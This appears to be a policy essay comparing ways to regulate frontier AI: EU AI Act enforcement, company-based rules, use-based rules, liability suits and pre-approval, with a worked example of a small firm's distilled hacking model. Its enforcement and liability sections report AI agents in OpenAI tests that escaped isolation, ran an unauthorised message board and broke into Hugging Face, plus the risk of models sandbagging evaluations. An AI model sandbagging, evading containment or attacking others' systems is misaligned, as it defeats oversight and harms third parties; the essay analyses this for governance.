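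Digital signatures, which companies already use for other purposes, can show whether someone has altered a log after writing it, but not whether the log was complete in the first place. Secure records made by the training chips themselves would be harder to falsify, but chips that can do this are much further from routine use. Neither method would easily reveal a second training run in a data centre that the developer never mentioned.

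### Repeating the tests

Test results are easier to verify because the AI Office can rerun the test. The office needs to use the same version of the model, the same questions and tools, and the same limit on computation, or the company can blame any difference in scores on the set-up. Even with identical set-ups, scores can differ noticeably by chance if the number of attempts is small.

The method is fairly mature, as the UK's AI Security Institute already tests leading models with their safeguards switched off. Anyone reading the random samples in a company's Model Report would also quickly spot a simple mistake like the one in the DeepSeek-R1 trial, where the answers stopped halfway.

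The office must also know that the model it tests is the one customers use. Engineers routinely check files by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. A model's hash will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. Comparing hashes is easy, but confirming that the company's servers are running the tested file is harder, and the office may need to inspect the servers.

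Repeating a developer's tests can expose false results but can't reveal what the developer didn't test, so the office also needs its own tests. It has invited tenders for technical help with AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the contract is for evaluating agents.

### Letting outsiders look inside

Outside evaluators usually see much less than a developer's own staff. They typically send requests through an interface and cannot examine the model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while it works), according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). METR warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". If o3 had deliberately done badly, METR could not have detected it without access to the model's internal reasoning.

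The Commission can now demand the access that METR lacked, but using it safely is difficult. Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights there but may let the developer observe the tests. Testing in a government facility prevents the developer from watching, but it creates a second copy of the weights that could be stolen and requires many suitable chips. Testing on the developer's premises has been tried more, including by METR and Redwood Research, which had a limited remit, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

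Suitable testers are also scarce. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This makes sense, since a company that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to criticise them. But developers are probably the main customers of the most experienced evaluators, so applying the requirement strictly would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

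### The Commission's gradual approach

The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This is reasonable for a small office, because engineers can often clear up in a meeting what would take weeks of letters. If a provider offers to add safeguards during these talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

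Christoph sees the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in 2023, and later against other platforms. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they persuaded platforms to take compliance more seriously. That effect depended on the Commission opening formal cases early. If dialogue with AI developers produces only vague assurances, the developers will have little reason to expect stronger enforcement.

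The Commission has also said that it will trust companies more if they follow the Code, and will focus on checking whether they keep to it. Other companies can expect more requests for information. This approach saves effort and rewards signing, but a signature is weak evidence of safe practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code before the incidents of 2026.

The Commission has opened new channels for reporting information that companies do not volunteer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build on a model can report a provider they believe has broken its duties. These companies are well placed to notice poor documentation, but they will rarely know how much compute the provider used. A separate tool lets people who work with model providers report possible violations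 securely. An employee may know about an abandoned test or an undeclared training run that would not appear in any document the AI Office requests.

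## Would rules aimed at companies, uses or harm fit better?

Many of the AI Act's difficulties come from sorting products and models before anyone knows what people will do with them. Legislators could instead regulate the companies that develop AI, regulate only its uses, make companies liable for harm, or require approval in advance. Rules aimed at companies would suit large developers better than the Act's categories do, especially for testing and internal use. They would do little about a dangerous model from a small firm, which is also a difficult case for the other designs.

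Suppose a firm with 20 employees uses the output of an open-weight model to train a smaller one that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The work takes 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the computation needed to write the training text. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the firm needs

2.6 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 1.8 million chip-hours

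At $2 an hour, that costs about $3.6 million. The firm sells the model to companies that test their own security, but a criminal could use it against hospitals. The model's training compute is about a quarter of the AI Act's threshold, and the Act does not list hacking as a high-risk use. The firm therefore faces none of the Act's heavier duties unless the Commission designates the model.

### Regulating the company

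In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could count spending on compute instead. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

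The paper compares AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and AI developers are similar because they keep changing their models and may use one model to build or supervise another. Medicines law can concentrate on the product because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous.

A company-based law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, so it would need nothing like the one-third rule in the AI Act's guidelines. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities they have found in the models they train, store or use. Between these reports, developers would also disclose important decisions, such as using a new form of training likely to make a model much more capable.

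The approach also deals better with combinations of models. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be alarming together even if neither is alarming alone. Hundreds of small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, although each is below the compute threshold. Some risks do not come from a model's properties at all, such as a spy stealing a new training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

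Duties on companies would also apply before release. Such a law would have covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026 whether or not the models were on the market, and it might have required the company to disclose the agents' unauthorised message board as a dangerous new propensity. Coverage before release is the clearest advantage over the AI Act, whose exclusion for testing led lawyers to argue about whether the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

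Spending is an even cruder guide than compute to what a particular model can do. A company could spend $1.2 billion on mediocre models and have the same duties as the leading developers. The sample text also applies only to work on models meant for "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so it might not cover a rich company that made only hacking or protein models.

A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. They add that the United States has only five to ten leading developers, so such a trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for a corporate group, but less so for independent firms that share their methods.

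The small firm in the example is a harder problem. If it spends $20 million a year on research, it reaches only 2% of the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. They think the leading companies would still need their own rules, since the most advanced models would pose new or greater risks. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, so they put more weight on making infrastructure harder to attack.

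That reply is candid, but it concedes the case. A spending trigger could sensibly replace the compute threshold for the largest developers if a regulator could also designate a dangerous model from anyone else, as the Commission already can. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would impose duties on the whole company. The EU's Code of Practice already works partly this way. It applies to developers of large models, but many of its measures, such as dividing responsibility among managers, concern how the company is run.

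Another design would have the industry write the rules. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that all the leading AI developers would have to answer to. Its rules would have the force of law, and a company could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute's precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American securities firms. Such a body could probably hire engineers and revise its tests faster than a ministry. Critics fear that the companies would capture it. Lawfare replies that carefully designed governance and a strong supervisor can prevent this. I expect capture to be harder to prevent in AI than in securities, because a handful of companies would supply most of the money and expertise, whereas the securities body oversees thousands of firms.

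### Regulating only the use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that legislators and developers expect too much of the model itself. In an essay introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Whether an output is harmful depends on the context, which the model often lacks.

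A security tester who wants a list of the weak points in a client's network needs the same answer as a criminal who plans to break into it. The model has only the request to go on, and the criminal can lie about the reason for it, so the developer can't reliably train the model to help the tester and refuse the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model.

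A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards belong in the product or its surroundings, but argues that others make sense in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional engineers judge "downstream" safety, such as how a self-driving car copes with particular roads, speed limits and weather. Research on the most advanced models is mostly about "upstream" safety, which includes whether a model can evade human control in any setting.

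Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about misuse, where a person intends harm, but their argument is much weaker when the model causes harm that no user intended. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a law that punished only harmful uses would have had no ill-intentioned user to punish. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users generally cannot detect a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training, and may themselves be its victims.

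They also dispute the common belief that use-based laws are a light burden, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On a literal reading, a small business might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good objection to loose drafting, but a narrower list of regulated uses, such as the AI Act's, avoids much of the problem.

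In the example of the small firm, a use-based law would add almost nothing, because breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime and the criminals would ignore a requirement to write an impact assessment. Outside defences, such as repairing the hospital's software, have an advantage over any rule about models because they make the hospital safer whether the attacker's model came from this firm, a large company or a foreign developer that no domestic regulator can reach. But these defences can take time, since hospitals often run old equipment that they can't update quickly, while the firm can publish its model in an afternoon.

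### Making companies answer for harm

Liability law does not require anyone to classify a model in advance. A company that carelessly causes harm has to pay for it, so it has a reason to take care with any technology it uses. But the person who sues usually has to prove that they were harmed, what caused the harm and, in an ordinary negligence case, that a careful company would have foreseen the danger and acted on it.

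California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that many people share. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

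These claims suit a case where the danger was greater than the damage. Hugging Face would have to prove its own losses to win compensation, but the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers everyone with a computer on the internet. A judge could then order changes before a worse incident happens.

The complaint calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". Its reasoning has several steps:

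1. OpenAI knew that its models were skilled at hacking and sometimes acted deceptively or destructively to finish a task.
2. It left out or removed safeguards during experiments.
3. It ran the tests in an environment with exploitable flaws.
4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.
5. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

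No court has ruled on these allegations. The fourth looks the most damaging, because OpenAI had already found and reset the agents' message board. It would be enough to expect that agents which had evaded their isolation once might reach an outsider's systems, without predicting that they would choose Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This helps OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it hardly helps the company argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since a careful company would plan for a danger that the whole industry has identified.

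The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers struggled to learn what happened, a private victim would probably do worse, at least until a court ordered OpenAI to hand over its records.

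The penalties may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That fine is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if a court counted violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

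Legislators or courts can also reduce what a claimant has to prove. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but usually still has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. It is hard to say what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 100 million conversations might be defective, or it might be as good as anyone can make it.

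If criminals used the small firm's model in an attack that cost hospitals $200 million, the hospitals would have to show which model was used, which may be impossible if the criminals ran it on their own computers. The firm could argue that the criminals are to blame and that another model would have served them just as well. Even if the hospitals won, a firm with $5 million in assets could pay only 2.5% of the damage, so liability deters a small firm least when the possible harm is greatest.

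Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, because an insurer would want to examine the model before covering it. But insurers would find it as hard as regulators do to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, so they might charge too little or refuse cover.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to join. Certification would protect developers from claims over their customers' misuse of a model, which would encourage them to accept checks that could change with the technology. But victims would lose a possible source of compensation, and certifiers competing for business might become lenient. Ball relies on government oversight to address this leniency, so the government would still need people who can tell a good safety test from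 a bad one.

### Approval before training or release

A regulator could also make a developer wait for permission, as medicines law does. This is attractive for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are published. It is also the only approach here that could stop a failure before it happens, if the developer needs permission to train or test the model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved towards this position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves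 itself, and control over the general pace of development. The law would let the government block risky training, but Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) compares the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. If a company produced three such models in a year, the waits would total 180 to 270 days under the law and 42 days under Anthropic's rule. Researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

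This rule addresses the use of one model to create another, which risk tiers largely ignore. A hidden flaw in the first model could affect the second before anyone has found it. But the rule depends on deciding which model is "much stronger", so it would have the same problems as capability tests.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei had asked for in September was already binding in the EU. This is fair for testing, security and incident reports. But the AI Act does not require a developer to wait for approval, and it does not limit the speed of automated research.

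Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is that requiring approval tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and long delays, as Anthropic can. A law could exempt smaller developers to address this, but then it would miss the firm with the hacking model. A better compromise might be to give every model above some modest size a short hacking test and hold back only those that did well. This would catch the firm's model if the firm submitted it honestly, but it would also mean testing many harmless models.

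A regulator deciding on approval before training would also have no model to test, and one deciding afterwards would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as the AI Office. A developer may also give its model new tools a week after approval, so the approval would have to cover later changes or expire.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The ban depends on what a system can do, so a small budget would not exempt a developer. In principle, that makes it better than a spending threshold at covering cheap but dangerous models, if their abilities are on the list.

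The drawback is that someone has to look for the traits. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before the bill existed, warned that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose them. A list of traits may also be too broad. An article in Reason magazine in November 2026 argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Supporters could answer that compulsory outside tests would make it harder for developers to avoid investigating, and that the ban should be broad if the aim is to stop development before superintelligence. The first answer is reasonable, but it turns the ban back into a testing regime, with the usual measurement problems.

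American developers may already need a kind of approval in practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. If so, the choice is partly about whether approval should follow published rules. Such rules would at least let developers prepare and let courts check whether officials had applied them fairly.

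### Laws that combine the triggers

Several laws already mix these approaches. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, and it now uses similar tests. South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a compute threshold with a separate category of "high-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending and health care.

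| Law or proposal | Trigger for the strictest duties on advanced AI | Test of the company's size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Signed; due to apply from January 2027 |
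| AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | None | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None based on a model | Research spending over $1 billion | Proposal |

The revenue test exempts small companies from SB 53's heaviest duties, but it measures sales rather than research spending. A start-up could raise $3 billion and spend half of it on training before it had any revenue. It would still have some duties once it trained a model above the compute threshold, but it would not have to publish a full safety framework unless the test counted spending.

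SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models used inside the company. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and normally send the state a summary of its assessments every three months. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law has a separate category for some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

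The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so SB 53's duty to report a loss of control probably did not apply. This may help explain why the cover of California's complaint cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance rather than SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim of unlawful business practices.

Keeping the trigger up to date is another problem. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. It wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and changes with the technology. Such a definition would match risk more closely than a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the centre would first need more reliable tests than those available now.

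ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the more basic objection that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is largely true of SB 53, which requires a company to publish a framework and follow it but lets the company decide most of what the framework contains. The objection is overstated for the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks, though it gives them much freedom to decide when they have done enough. The case for SB 53's approach is that public promises are easier to enforce than a vague standard of adequacy, and that they give outsiders evidence for writing stricter rules later.

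Congress could still override the American state laws. In June 2026 a leading developer proposed writing them into federal law and barring the states from regulating the same matters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours a narrower override that would leave the states free to legislate on child safety, consumer protection and anything else outside the federal law's safety functions. Neither plan appears to have become law by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled but thinks this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

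The small firm's hacking model falls below all the state and Korean compute thresholds. It would need about 38 times as much training compute to reach 10^26 operations, and the firm's revenue is far too low for the heaviest American duties to apply. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came closer to covering the model because it expressly included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. But the firm spent only $3.6 million, and the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

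A distillation clause with a lower cost limit and without that second condition could cover such a firm. It would also cover many harmless small models, since developers routinely use distillation to make models cheaper to run. Legislators could limit the clause to models that do well on a standard hacking test, but the firm would then have to run the test and report the result. For now, the AI Act's designation power is the only provision in the table that could place this model under the strictest duties, and the Commission would first have to find out that the model exists.
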